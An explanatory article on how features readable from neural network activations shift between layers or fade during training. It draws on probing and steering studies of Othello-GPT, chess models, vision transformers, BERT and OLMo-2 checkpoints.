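# Why world-state features move between layers or fade during neural network training

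## What does it mean for a world-state feature to move or fade?

A neural network that learns to predict sequences often builds an internal description of the situation behind them. A world-state feature is one property of that situation, such as the colour of the disc on one square of a game board, that a researcher can read from the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). During training, a feature can move, so that it is easiest to read in one layer early on and in a different layer later. It can also fade, becoming harder to read after it was easy to read.

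Much of the detailed work on world-state features uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, starting from four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can recolour discs several squares away, so anyone who has only a list of the moves must replay the game to work out who holds each square.

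Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal play. Its only task was next-token prediction. Each token is a move, named by which of 60 squares the player places a disc on, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next move based on the moves so far. Training compares those probabilities with the move that actually followed and adjusts the network's weights to make that move more likely. Nobody gave the network the rules or a picture of the board. Its top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed all games starting with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data. However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From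 States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves climbs as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58.

### Reading a board from activations

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers. At each move's position in the sequence it maintains a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back, an arrangement that the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, sets out in detail. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

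$$x^{mid} = x^{l} + \sum_h Att_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{mid} + MLP(x^{mid})$$

Here the attention heads (Att) bring in information from earlier moves, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. Because the layer adds their outputs to its input, a feature present after layer 2 remains in the sum after layer 3 unless layer 3 adds something that cancels it or is large enough to obscure it.

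Researchers use probes to find out what a residual stream holds. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. A linear probe takes the activation vector $h$ and outputs $softmax(Wh + b)$, a probability for each possible answer ("black", "white", "empty"). The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples without changing the network. A nonlinear probe adds a step of computation between the activations and the output, so it can detect more complex encodings, but it may also do some of the computation that researchers then attribute to the network.

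Decodability is the accuracy that a given kind of probe reaches at a given layer. It measures how easily the probe can read a feature, not how much information the layer contains. By the data processing inequality, a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, although a single move's position can gain information because attention copies it from other positions. Yet in the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, layers became steadily easier to read with depth. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion next to a dump of raw bytes. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph would help someone who needs to run from the lion.

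How accurately a linear probe can read the board state from Othello-GPT depends on how the squares are labelled. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Their linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a nonlinear probe's error rate was as low as 1.7%, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy.

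A probe alone can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Both groups therefore edited the activations to change the colour of a square, and checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream. The edited network averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 if its predictions had not responded to the edit. So the network's representation of the board affects which moves it predicts.

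In a second case, described in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written out character by character. In the eight-layer version, linear probes correctly identified the contents of a square 99.1% of the time, and were most accurate at layer 6. Probes for player skill, a property of the players rather than the board, were most accurate at the final layer, so two features of one network can have quite different profiles across its layers.

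These accuracies mean little without baselines for comparison. In Li and colleagues' data, answering "empty" for every square is right 52.95% of the time. Picking the most common state of each square at each point in the game gets 61.8%, by Nanda and colleagues' count, and a linear probe on an Othello-GPT with random, untrained weights gets more than 70%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a higher baseline, a predictor that used the record of which squares had been played, by whom and how long ago, but could not simulate flips. It reached about 80%. A linear black/white probe scores 74%, below that baseline, so disc placement alone can account for its score. The mine/yours probe, at 99%, is far above it.

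### The layer-by-checkpoint grid

To watch a feature develop, we need checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training. A layer-by-checkpoint grid has checkpoints on one axis, layers on the other, and the feature's decodability in each cell. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) includes a forerunner of this grid, the "what-when-where plot", for a chess program. We can fill in the grid with either refitted or frozen probes. A refitted probe is trained from scratch at every checkpoint, so it can follow a feature whose encoding shifts. A frozen probe is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others, so it tests whether the old encoding still works.

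*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of this kind for image classifiers and defines migration as a change during training in the layer where a feature is most detectable. The researchers found most of their features with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active units from a large learned dictionary. They note that linear probes are enough for a feature defined in advance, like the colour of a square.

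An invented example with three layers and three checkpoints makes the vocabulary concrete. The scores are accuracy above chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

| Checkpoint | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.86 |
| Midway | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.40 |
| Late | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.92 |

The centre of gravity is the average of the layer numbers, with the scores as weights. For the midway checkpoint that is (1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.7) / (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7), or 3.6 / 1.5, which gives 2.40. (Järve and colleagues compute a similar "layer center", with a more elaborate weighting that first discards weak scores.)

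Someone who probed only layer 3 would see the feature's decodability rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and then fall to 0.2. This is late fading, a fall in decodability after an earlier peak. Someone who reported the best layer at each checkpoint would see 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, as if the network were steadily learning the feature better. Both sets of numbers are correct, because the feature migrated from layer 3 to layer 2, with a tie along the way. It faded at layer 3 but not in the network as a whole.

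The centre of gravity shows movement between layers, but it has to be read together with the scores because it can't show a loss by itself. Between the early and midway checkpoints it drops by almost half a layer, even though every layer improved, since layer 2 improved the most. If all three late scores were a tenth of their size, the centre would still be 1.92.

### Down a column or along a row

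Late fading is a drop within one column of the grid, at a single layer as training continues. It is easy to confuse with a drop along a row, from a middle layer to the last layer of one finished network, and the literature has many more examples of drops along a row. In the finished Othello-GPT, for example, the error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe rises from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8. Nanda and colleagues also probed for which discs the latest move had flipped. Their probe's F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, peaks at 97.1 and falls to 96.3 by the last layer they list.

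Larger drops appear in language models, for features that are not world state. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, probed 21 models for the position of a question's answer in a long prompt. On both of their tasks, accuracy peaked before the output layer in every model. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, it fell from 89.7% at layer 12 of 24 to 62.1% at the end. Each of these results is a single row, so it can't show whether accuracy at the last layer fell during training or was never higher. The toy grid's late row also drops, from 0.8 to 0.2, and only the rows above it show that layer 3 was once at 0.7.

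Even with checkpoints, the two directions can be hard to tell apart. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a public language model, Pythia-1.4B, through pretraining and probed for which task a prompt had paired with which name (again not a world state). The gap between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily to 0.317. This need not mean fading at the final layer, because a gap also widens when both layers improve and the best layer improves faster. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that their result does not show information disappearing at the final layer.

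Probe accuracy can also decline in a way that fits neither axis of the grid. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a network that solves puzzles step by step. Probes fitted at the end of the puzzle's clues fell almost to zero accuracy as the solution progressed. The decline occurred within single puzzles, with the same weights throughout. It was also only apparent, because the probes in the middle layers still ranked true answers above false ones perfectly, and only the threshold for a positive prediction was no longer right.

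### Four explanations of a fall

If a column of real data shows a genuine drop, like the toy grid's layer 3 going from 0.7 to 0.2, there are four main possible causes. More than one can act in the same network.

The drop at layer 3 may be a measurement error. In that case, the feature is as available there as before, and the drop comes from a frozen probe that no longer fits, a bad cut-off, or test games that differ between checkpoints. A refitted probe on a fixed set of games should then give a value near 0.7 for the late checkpoint instead of 0.2. The corrected centre of gravity would be 2.22 instead of 1.92, so the feature would still have moved towards the earlier layers, but less far.

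The network may instead have compressed the feature. In that case, layer 3 still retains what the next move depends on, such as which squares are legal, but has discarded the rest of the board or encoded it more compactly. A probe for legal moves should then do at least as well on layer 3 late in training as it did midway through, while the full-board probe stays low. A nonlinear probe should recover part of the missing 0.5 if layer 3 encoded the detail more compactly, but very little if layer 3 discarded it.

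A third possibility is that the copy at layer 3 became redundant. Once the board is readable at layer 2, a readable copy one layer later no longer improves the predictions, so training can overwrite it. If so, layer 2 should rise before layer 3 falls, as it does in the toy grid. Activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another and measures the effect on the output, offers another test. Late in training, replacing the board code at layer 2 should change the predicted moves, while replacing what is left of it at layer 3 should have little effect. If an experimenter held layer 2 down at 0.1 throughout training, layer 3 should stay high.

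Finally, something else may have replaced the feature. The network may have switched to a different encoding of the same board, as different as mine/yours is from black/white, or found a way to choose moves without using the full board. Nanda and colleagues' work makes the second possibility more plausible, since they found that late in a game the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the complete board does. If the encoding changed, a probe that uses the right labels should improve at layer 3 at the same time as the old probe gets worse. If the network found a new strategy instead, changing the labels wouldn't help. The evidence would be at layer 2, where the probe would still score 0.8 but editing the board would change the predicted moves less than it did midway through training.

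## Do features move between layers during training, and in which direction?

Features move between layers during training, but not in the same direction in every network. In the one study designed to measure migration, features of an image classifier moved mostly to earlier layers, and most of this movement happened early in training. In language models, some kinds of information moved to earlier layers and others to later ones. None of these features represents a board or map state, so these results are only indirect evidence of how world-state features might behave.

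### Tracking features through an image classifier

Järve and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. The researchers analysed only this token's activations. Their main dataset was ImageNet-1k, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and the network reached 72.55% accuracy on it. They repeated the work on Mixed 10, which groups ImageNet images into broader classes.

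Most features in an image classifier have no labels to train a probe on, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each epoch and layer. Each SAE represents the class token's 192 numbers using a dictionary of 960 candidate features. Each feature has an activation profile, which lists how strongly it responds to each test image.

The hard part is deciding whether a feature at epoch 5, layer 9 is the same as one at epoch 100, layer 4. Järve and colleagues compute two scores. Both are Spearman rank correlations, which check whether two profiles put the images in the same order. For the fixed-SAE score, they apply the original SAE unchanged at the new epoch and layer. This works like a frozen probe, and the score drops if the network has moved the feature to a different direction. For the independent-SAE score, they compare the original feature with every feature of the SAE trained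 at the new location and keep the best match. That copes with a change of direction, but only if the second SAE happened to learn the feature. The final similarity is the higher of the two:

$$r_k = \max\left(s_k^{fixed},\; s_k^{independent}\right)$$

Taking the higher score reduces the risk of missing a feature that is still there, but it increases the risk of false matches. For example, a feature for dogs might match an earlier feature for animals in general. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) avoids the matching step by using crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary for several checkpoints.

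Each feature now has its own layer-by-checkpoint grid of similarity scores. Järve and colleagues discard every score below half of the highest one, not counting the feature's perfect match with itself. They then compute a layer centre for each epoch $t$:

$$P_{\ell,t} = \frac{K_{\ell,t}\, e^{S_{\ell,t}}}{\sum_j K_{j,t}\, e^{S_{j,t}}}, \qquad m_t = \sum_\ell r_\ell P_{\ell,t}$$

Here $S$ is the similarity score, $K$ is 1 if the score passed the cutoff and 0 otherwise, and $r_\ell$ is the layer's number. In the toy grid from earlier, suppose the feature was found in the late checkpoint at layer 2. The highest score elsewhere is 0.7, so the cutoff is 0.35. Only layer 3 passes at the early checkpoint, layers 2 and 3 pass with equal scores at the middle one, and only layer 2 passes at the late one. The centre moves from 3 to 2.5 to 2, slightly farther than the plain centre of gravity did (2.86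 to 1.92).

A feature's drift is its average layer over the last 5% of its active epochs minus its average layer over the first 5%, with more weight on epochs where the feature is strong and concentrated in few layers. Järve and colleagues call a feature migratory if it drifts by more than one layer, so the toy feature would narrowly fail to qualify. Features that are readable across many layers go in a separate "spread" class, which by their formula includes any feature that is equally strong in four or more of the 12 layers. Stable features drift by less than half a layer and spend at least 70% of their weighted active time within one layer of their main location. Features between stable and migratory are left unclassified.

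At most 4% of the features moved to deeper layers, whichever epoch and layer the researchers started from. Features moved to earlier layers more often, especially in the first part of training, and the average drift was about 2.5 layers where this movement was strongest. Movement towards earlier layers was most common among features found in early layers on ImageNet-1k, and among those found in later layers on Mixed 10. The deeper layers stabilised first and most fully, and little migration remained by the end of training.

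Järve and colleagues saw no notable link between what a feature represented and how it moved. The mix of features did change during training. In the sample they labelled, the share specific to one image class grew from 70 of 825 at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300.

Some of the movement may come from the choice of starting layer. Features found in the first layer after one epoch tended to move deeper, though rarely by more than one layer, while those found in the last layer moved earlier. A feature picked at either end of the network can only move in one direction, so noisy matches alone could produce this pattern. Noisy matches wouldn't easily explain why movement towards earlier layers was so much more common overall.

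Layer-wise learning-rate decay might explain both of Järve and colleagues' main results. They used a coefficient of 0.75. In its usual form, this method multiplies the learning rate by 0.75 for each layer further from the output, so the first of 12 layers would have about 4% of the last layer's learning rate (0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.042). Deep layers would then tend to acquire features and settle first, and the slower early layers would catch up later, which would look like migration towards the input on the grid. This is conjecture, since they report no run without the decay.

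Järve and colleagues' study has other limits, most of which they list themselves. They trained the network only to predict labels, so the results may not carry over to networks that learn without labels, and they didn't repeat the experiment over several random seeds. The class token may behave differently from the patch tokens, which keep more information about where things are in the image. The SAEs can miss features, and they were trained for only 150 epochs because training to convergence would have taken too much compute. Järve and colleagues leave the simpler experiment, with labelled features and linear probes, to future work. That experiment would apply most directly to the squares of a board.

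### Up and down in language models

Most earlier measurements of this kind were made on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2020) probed ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, for parts of speech. Early in training, the layers near the output did worse than those near the input, and then they improved. This information therefore became readable first in the layers near the input and later in those near the output.

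*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) followed nine kinds of linguistic information through 2 million training steps of BERT, in five versions with different random starting weights. The researchers trained one probe on a weighted mixture of all layers and used the weights it learned to calculate an average layer, which they called the centre of gravity. Järve and colleagues' layer centre is also an average, but it uses a separate score for each layer instead of learned weights.

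A layer's weight can fall because a neighbouring layer has become more useful, even if the feature is as readable from the first layer as before. A shift in the centre of these weights is therefore weaker evidence of migration than a shift in separate scores for each layer.

Between steps 100 and 1,000, the centres for all nine tasks dipped into the lower half of the network. They then climbed until about step 10,000. Over the next several hundred thousand steps, they moved apart. Syntax settled in the middle layers, topic moved lower, and sentiment and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) moved higher. Question answering also moved higher, but by less, and the probe barely beat chance on it.

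These depths were very similar across the five versions, but the directions the probes used differed by more than 80° between versions, where 90° means unrelated. A network can thus encode information at a predictable depth without using a predictable direction. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues stress that their study is correlational.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. BERT's general climb ended by step 10,000, or 0.5% of its training. One epoch is 0.33% of the image classifier's training, so a climb that brief would fall almost entirely between its first few checkpoints. But the networks differ in data, training goal and learning rates, and nobody has measured both with the same method.

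A newer grid shows movement that reporting only the average layer would hide. In *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025) studied every saved checkpoint of XLM-R, a 12-layer model trained on many languages, without training probes. To test for language, they took two French sentences with different meanings and an English translation of one of them, and checked whether the network placed the two French sentences closer together. To test for meaning, they checked whether it placed a sentence closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence in the translation's language. They did this for 36 languages.

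Early in training, the language of a sentence was easy to identify from most layers. Later, this information was concentrated in the lower layers and the output layer. Meaning became easier to identify from every layer, especially the deeper ones. Because language identity ended up at both ends of the network, its centre of gravity could fall in the middle layers, where it was weakest.

How long such movement lasts also varies. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the language model Apertus, each depth kept the same broad linguistic role from the first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens, onwards. But *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that in OLMo-2, the layers from which a fact's position in the prompt can be read were still shifting after more than 400 billion tokens. Ravulapalli and Chadha also had to select different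 layers at different checkpoints to read pairings of names and tasks, but they don't report in which direction the layers shifted.

### An intermediate answer that stays in place

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on two-step questions about 2,000 invented entities linked by 200 invented relations. Answering such a question requires first identifying an unstated intermediate entity, as one must identify Jane Austen to say where the author of *Emma* was born. The network has to work out this entity from the input, as it does a world-state feature, but the entity is a single fact and not the state of a changing world.

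The network first memorised its training questions. Later it could answer questions that combined facts in new ways, if each fact had already appeared in training in combination with others. Later still, it could answer some questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own.

Ye and colleagues located the intermediate entity with a form of activation patching that checks for a specific new answer. If the activation for "the author of *Emma*" encodes Austen, then inserting it into a question about where the author of *Hamlet* was born should change the answer from Stratford to Steventon. During memorisation, this almost never worked at any layer. Once the network began to generalise, it worked mainly in the middle layers, and the location stayed consistent from then on. Ye and colleagues therefore found no evidence that the entity moved between layers after generalisation began.

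The intermediate entity was readable at layer 5 well before the network could reuse it in another question. Ye and colleagues also applied the network's own output step to layer 5, a technique called the logit lens. For facts that appeared in the two-step training questions, this gave the right intermediate entity 92.1% of the time even during memorisation, and 99.9% by the last phase. Anyone relying only on a grid of probe scores would have dated the feature's arrival too early.

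Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the setup and examined all layers at three points in training. At step 3,000, the final answer was already appearing although the intermediate entity had not clearly formed, which suggests that the network had memorised whole questions. By step 100,000, the network switched from the first reasoning step to the second at layer 5, and it still did so when training ended at step 3.5 million. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer where this switch happens changes only during early memorisation. They seem to have found weaker evidence of the intermediate entity during memorisation than Ye and colleagues, who reported 92.1%, perhaps because the two groups examined different moments in that phase.

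One of Ye and colleagues' experiments produced a decline, but not a move between layers. They withheld a set of direct facts, such as who wrote *Emma*, but kept the two-step questions that depend on them. Other direct facts in the training data had the same intermediate entities as answers, so the network could still have learned to name them. Early in training, the network answered some of the withheld direct questions correctly. It then lost this ability while its accuracy on new two-step questions kept rising. Ye and colleagues infer that the network first used a directly readable encoding of the intermediate entity, then replaced it with one that worked for reasoning but couldn't be read out in the same way.

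### Why a feature might move

A feature might move to an earlier layer because more layers can then use it. Layer 6 can only use what layers 1 to 5 have computed, so a feature that first appears in the last layer can't be used in any further steps.

Zhang and colleagues found this kind of dependence in a fully trained network. When they blocked layers 6 to 8 from attending to the position that holds the intermediate entity, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Blocking the same layers from attending to the entity in a single-step question had little effect. So the second step depends on the first being finished by about layer 5. But the intermediate entity was already in place there when generalisation began, and nobody observed the second step causing it to move down from a higher layer. It remains a conjecture that this dependence causes migration. One could test it by training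 networks on tasks that need different numbers of later steps and comparing which layer the same feature ends up in.

Brain recordings offer weaker support. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) used language model activations to predict the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. The layer that gave the best predictions slowly shifted earlier as models became larger and were trained longer. Cheng and Antonello suggest that an early phase, in which the model builds a rich description of the text, gets squeezed into fewer layers, perhaps because it saturates. However, their measure covers whole layers, so it can't show that any particular feature moved.

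The layer where a probe reads a feature best may also not be the layer where the network uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a fully trained language model that infers how much its conversation partner knows about a subject. Probe accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8, but swapping the activations there had almost no effect on the late layers (0.01, where 1 is the full effect). At layer 36 the effect was 0.86, although by layer 40 the probe was close to chance. So if the peak at layer 8 moved during training, the layer where the network uses the information might not change.

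The drift may have a more mundane cause. When an early layer learns to compute a feature, the residual stream often keeps that feature readable in later layers. The feature's centre then moves earlier because the feature has spread, even if no layer has lost it. Järve and colleagues exclude spread features from their migratory class, but their average drift covers all features, so spreading could account for some of the 2.5-layer shift.

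A feature might move to higher layers when it comes to depend on more context. Each layer of attention can combine information that earlier layers have gathered, so a judgement that draws on many distant words may need more layers. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) gives indirect support from a network that had finished training on sequences produced by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unseen states. The further back a token was, the higher the layer where probes identified it most accurately. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suspect that the late gains in sentiment and inference come from better use of long-range context, because those gains coincide with the move to higher layers. Neither group changed how much context a feature needed and then checked whether the feature moved, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

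The two ideas imply opposite shifts for an Othello board. A network might at first predict a disc's colour from the last few moves and only later in training learn to track a long chain of flips, which would move the board state to later layers. But the network also has to work out legal moves from the board, and computing the board in earlier layers would leave more layers for that.

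## When does a falling curve reflect only where or how one measured?

If features can move between layers during training, the curve from one fixed layer can fall while the network as a whole loses nothing. A poorly placed cutoff, the probe's random starting weights or a change in the test data can also produce a misleading fall. In the most detailed example, from the language model OLMo-2-7B, a test at one layer succeeded half the time early in training and much less often later. The choice of layer seems to account for most, but not all, of that fall.

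### A pointer to one fact in a list

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* examines how language models answer questions about short lists. A typical prompt states four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", then asks what Petra eats. The model could find the right fact by name (the one about Petra) or by position (the first one) before retrieving the food from it.

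The paper's main claim is that models use position. The claim concerns the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A question moves this vector to a "fact address", a direction that encodes which of the stated facts the question is about, whatever that fact happens to say. For a list $C$ and a question $q$ about fact number $p$, the vector after layer $\ell$ is roughly

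$$h_\ell(C,q) \approx c_C + a_p$$

Here $c_C$ depends on the list, while $a_p$ is the address of the $p$-th fact and is the same for every list. For a given list, subtracting the vector for a question about fact 1 from the vector for a question about fact 2 cancels the $c_C$ terms and leaves $a_2 - a_1$. The average of this difference over many lists is the "ordinal vector" from fact 1 to fact 2.

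The address depends on the fact's position in the list rather than the name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In 99.2% of cases with a double subject like this, the vector in Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the address of the right fact than to the address matching the name's position.

A fact address is a state of the context, not of a simulated world. The list never changes and the model has no rules to apply to it, whereas every move in Othello changes the board. The results therefore apply to board features only by analogy, but they are useful here because they include several measurements of the same checkpoints at many layers.

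One of these measurements is a steering test. The experimenter gives the model a new list, with new names and foods, and asks about the first fact, for example. Without changing the question, the experimenter adds the ordinal vector from fact 1 to fact 2 once, at the last token and after one chosen layer. The test succeeds if the model names the second fact's food instead of the first's.

The success rate has a baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is how often the model names the target food by luck, measured with a random direction of the same length. The ceiling is the success rate of a stronger edit, which replaces the whole vector at that spot with the one the model produces when the question is about the second fact. Even this edit doesn't always change the answer, because the original question is still there in the earlier tokens. In the finished Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinal vector succeeded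 in 84.1% of cases, the stronger edit in 96.9%, and random directions in almost none.

### From names to order of mention

The study applies the same tests to ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 5 billion training tokens to the released model. At the first checkpoint, the vector seemed to depend on the name in the question instead of the order of the facts.

Swapping two facts in a list can distinguish these codes. Suppose the question switches from Alice to Bob, once with each order of the facts. If the vector encodes the name, it should change in the same direction both times, so the cosine between the two changes should be near +1. If it encodes the order, the change should reverse, because Bob's fact comes second in one list and first in the other, and the cosine should be near −1. The measured cosine was +0.98 at 5 billion tokens, +0.25 at 17 billion and −0.61 at 42 billion.

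The cosine near +1 at 5 billion tokens doesn't prove that the model ever looked facts up by name, because it answered only 1.3% of questions correctly at that point. The two questions differ only in the name, so a network that didn't use the list would also give a cosine near +1. The safer conclusion is that coding by order emerged between 5 and 42 billion tokens.

The address was also readable before the model could use it. The study measures readability by averaging the fact addresses over some lists and checking how well they predict the vectors for a list left out of the average. The measure is R², the share of the variation between questions that the addresses explain. At 17 billion tokens, R² had already reached 0.29 at the best layer, although the model's accuracy of 24.9% was no better than guessing among four foods.

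### One layer and the best layer

The steering test compares all checkpoints at block 16, which is the 17th of the model's 32 layers because numbering starts at zero. The R² values instead come from whichever layer scored highest at each checkpoint. The table shows eight of the ten checkpoints. The first four result columns are percentages, and the last is calculated from three of them.

| Training tokens | Correct answers, no edit | Ordinal vector, block 16 | Random direction, block 16 | Ceiling, block 16 | Best-layer R² (block) | Vector's share of ceiling |
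|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | 50.0 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 0.52 (13) | 0.62 |
| 105 billion | 63.9 | 23.7 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 0.61 (13) | 0.76 |
| 210 billion | 67.4 | 50.1 | 9.3 | 56.8 | 0.74 (13) | 0.86 |
| 416 billion | 79.9 | 46.0 | 6.3 | 55.9 | 0.71 (13) | 0.80 |
| 839 billion | 86.1 | 21.7 | 4.6 | 29.7 | 0.62 (13) | 0.68 |
| 1.7 trillion | 91.5 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 35.9 | 0.69 (14) | 0.63 |
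| 3.9 trillion | 89.2 | 14.6 | 2.5 | 24.3 | 0.66 (13) | 0.56 |
| Released model | 92.4 | 33.1 | 1.8 | 61.8 | 0.71 (14) | 0.52 |

The success rate of edits with the ordinal vector at block 16 peaks at 50.1% at 210 billion tokens, falls to 14.6% at 3.9 trillion and recovers to 33.1% in the released model. Over the same period, the address remains readable in some layer, with a best-layer R² between 0.62 and 0.74, and the model gets better at the task, with accuracy on unedited questions rising from 67% to 92%. The success rate alone would therefore suggest a late fading that the other two measures don't show.

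*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* attributes the decline to movement between layers. In finished models, the role of the vector at the last token changes with depth. In shallow layers, even the ceiling edit has no effect. In the next window of layers, the vector works as an address, and after that it increasingly carries the answer itself. One can identify the stage by inserting a vector from a different list. The model answers with a food from its own list if the vector holds an address, but the other list's food starts to appear if it holds an answer. In one late layer of Gemma-3-4B, the model combined "baked trout" from one list with "apple crumble" from the other and answered "baked apple crumble".

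The window can end abruptly. In Gemma, the ordinal vector succeeded in 44.3% of cases at block 22 and in none at block 23. If a window like this shifted by one layer during training, a curve measured at a fixed layer could drop to zero. In OLMo-2-7B, the ordinal vector worked at some layers at 42 billion tokens, at none at 105 billion, at some again from 210 billion to 1.7 trillion, and at none at 3.9 trillion. Only the released model showed all the stages in an unbroken sequence.

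The ceiling supports this explanation because it also fell, from 56.8% at 210 billion tokens to 24.3% at 3.9 trillion, even though it doesn't depend on the ordinal vector. By then, even inserting the correct vector for the other question at block 16 rarely changed the answer. In the finished models, this is typical of layers before the window, presumably because later layers can still use the words of the question. Block 16 had therefore probably become too early. If it had become too late, the inserted vector would already have carried the answer and the ceiling should have stayed high, as it did in Gemma at block 23 (96%).

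It is harder to tell where the window moved. The study's rule for choosing the most effective layer at each checkpoint gives block 22 at 3.9 trillion tokens, an apparent move of six layers, but this may be only the rule's default. If no layer passes a minimum score, the rule uses the layer at the same relative depth as block 20 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. In a 32-layer network where the study tests every second layer, that is block 22. The rule also gives block 22 at 5 billion tokens, when steering had no effect.

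The rule picked block 16 for the released model, so using that layer gives the released model an advantage over checkpoints whose best layer was elsewhere. Some of the recovery at the end could come from this choice.

The stable R² also doesn't prove that the address kept working in another layer. The two curves come from different layers and measure different things. A high R² at block 13 shows that the address is readable there, but later layers may not use it in that form. A fairer comparison would follow the steering test at its best layer. The study did run a coarser version of that test, with fewer prompts and on every other layer. At 3.9 trillion tokens, steering at any tested layer failed to improve on the unedited answers by even ten percentage points. This version could have missed a narrow range of layers where steering works, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the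 address working as well as before in a different layer.

Taking a score from the best layer can also inflate it, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured how far directions for moral dilemmas overlapped with directions for the moral concepts involved. The overlap exceeded that for mismatched concepts by 0.074 at each dilemma's best layer, but by 0.052 when averaged over all layers. This bias seems negligible for the fact addresses, since the best R² among all 32 layers was 0.00 at 5 billion tokens.

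### What the layer does not explain

If block 16 had simply become the wrong place to edit, one would expect the ordinal vector and the ceiling to lose and regain their effect together. The last column of the table checks this. It takes the vector's success rate and the ceiling, subtracts the random baseline from each, and divides the first by the second. At 210 billion tokens, the vector achieved

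$$\frac{50.1 - 9.3}{56.8 - 9.3} \approx 0.86$$

of what the ceiling edit achieved. This share then fell at every checkpoint in the series, to 0.56 at 3.9 trillion tokens and 0.52 in the released model. It kept falling at the end even though the ceiling recovered to 61.8%, above its earlier peak.

If the share had stayed at 0.86, the vector would have succeeded in about 21% of cases at 3.9 trillion tokens. So the lower ceiling accounts for most of the drop from 50.1% to 14.6%, and the smaller share accounts for the rest. In the released model, the vector succeeded in 33.1% of cases, but a share of 0.86 would have given about 53%, slightly more than the original peak.

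The study estimates the ordinal vector anew at each checkpoint, so an outdated direction doesn't explain the fall. The address may have come to vary more from list to list, so that an average vector fitted each list less well. This happens in some layers of finished models. Between blocks 17 and 21 of Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinal vector succeeded less than 1% of the time, while whole vectors from other lists selected the right fact in 30–36% of cases. In OLMo-2-7B at 3.9 trillion tokens, whole vectors from other lists also still worked in some layers.

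But another measurement at block 16 is evidence against a steady loss of uniformity. For lists of two facts, the study compared the change between questions with the average change, using new names. The cosine was 0.79 at 210 billion tokens, 0.77 at 3.9 trillion and 0.85 in the released model. The direction was therefore most consistent in the released model, where the vector's share of the ceiling was lowest. Lists of four facts might behave differently.

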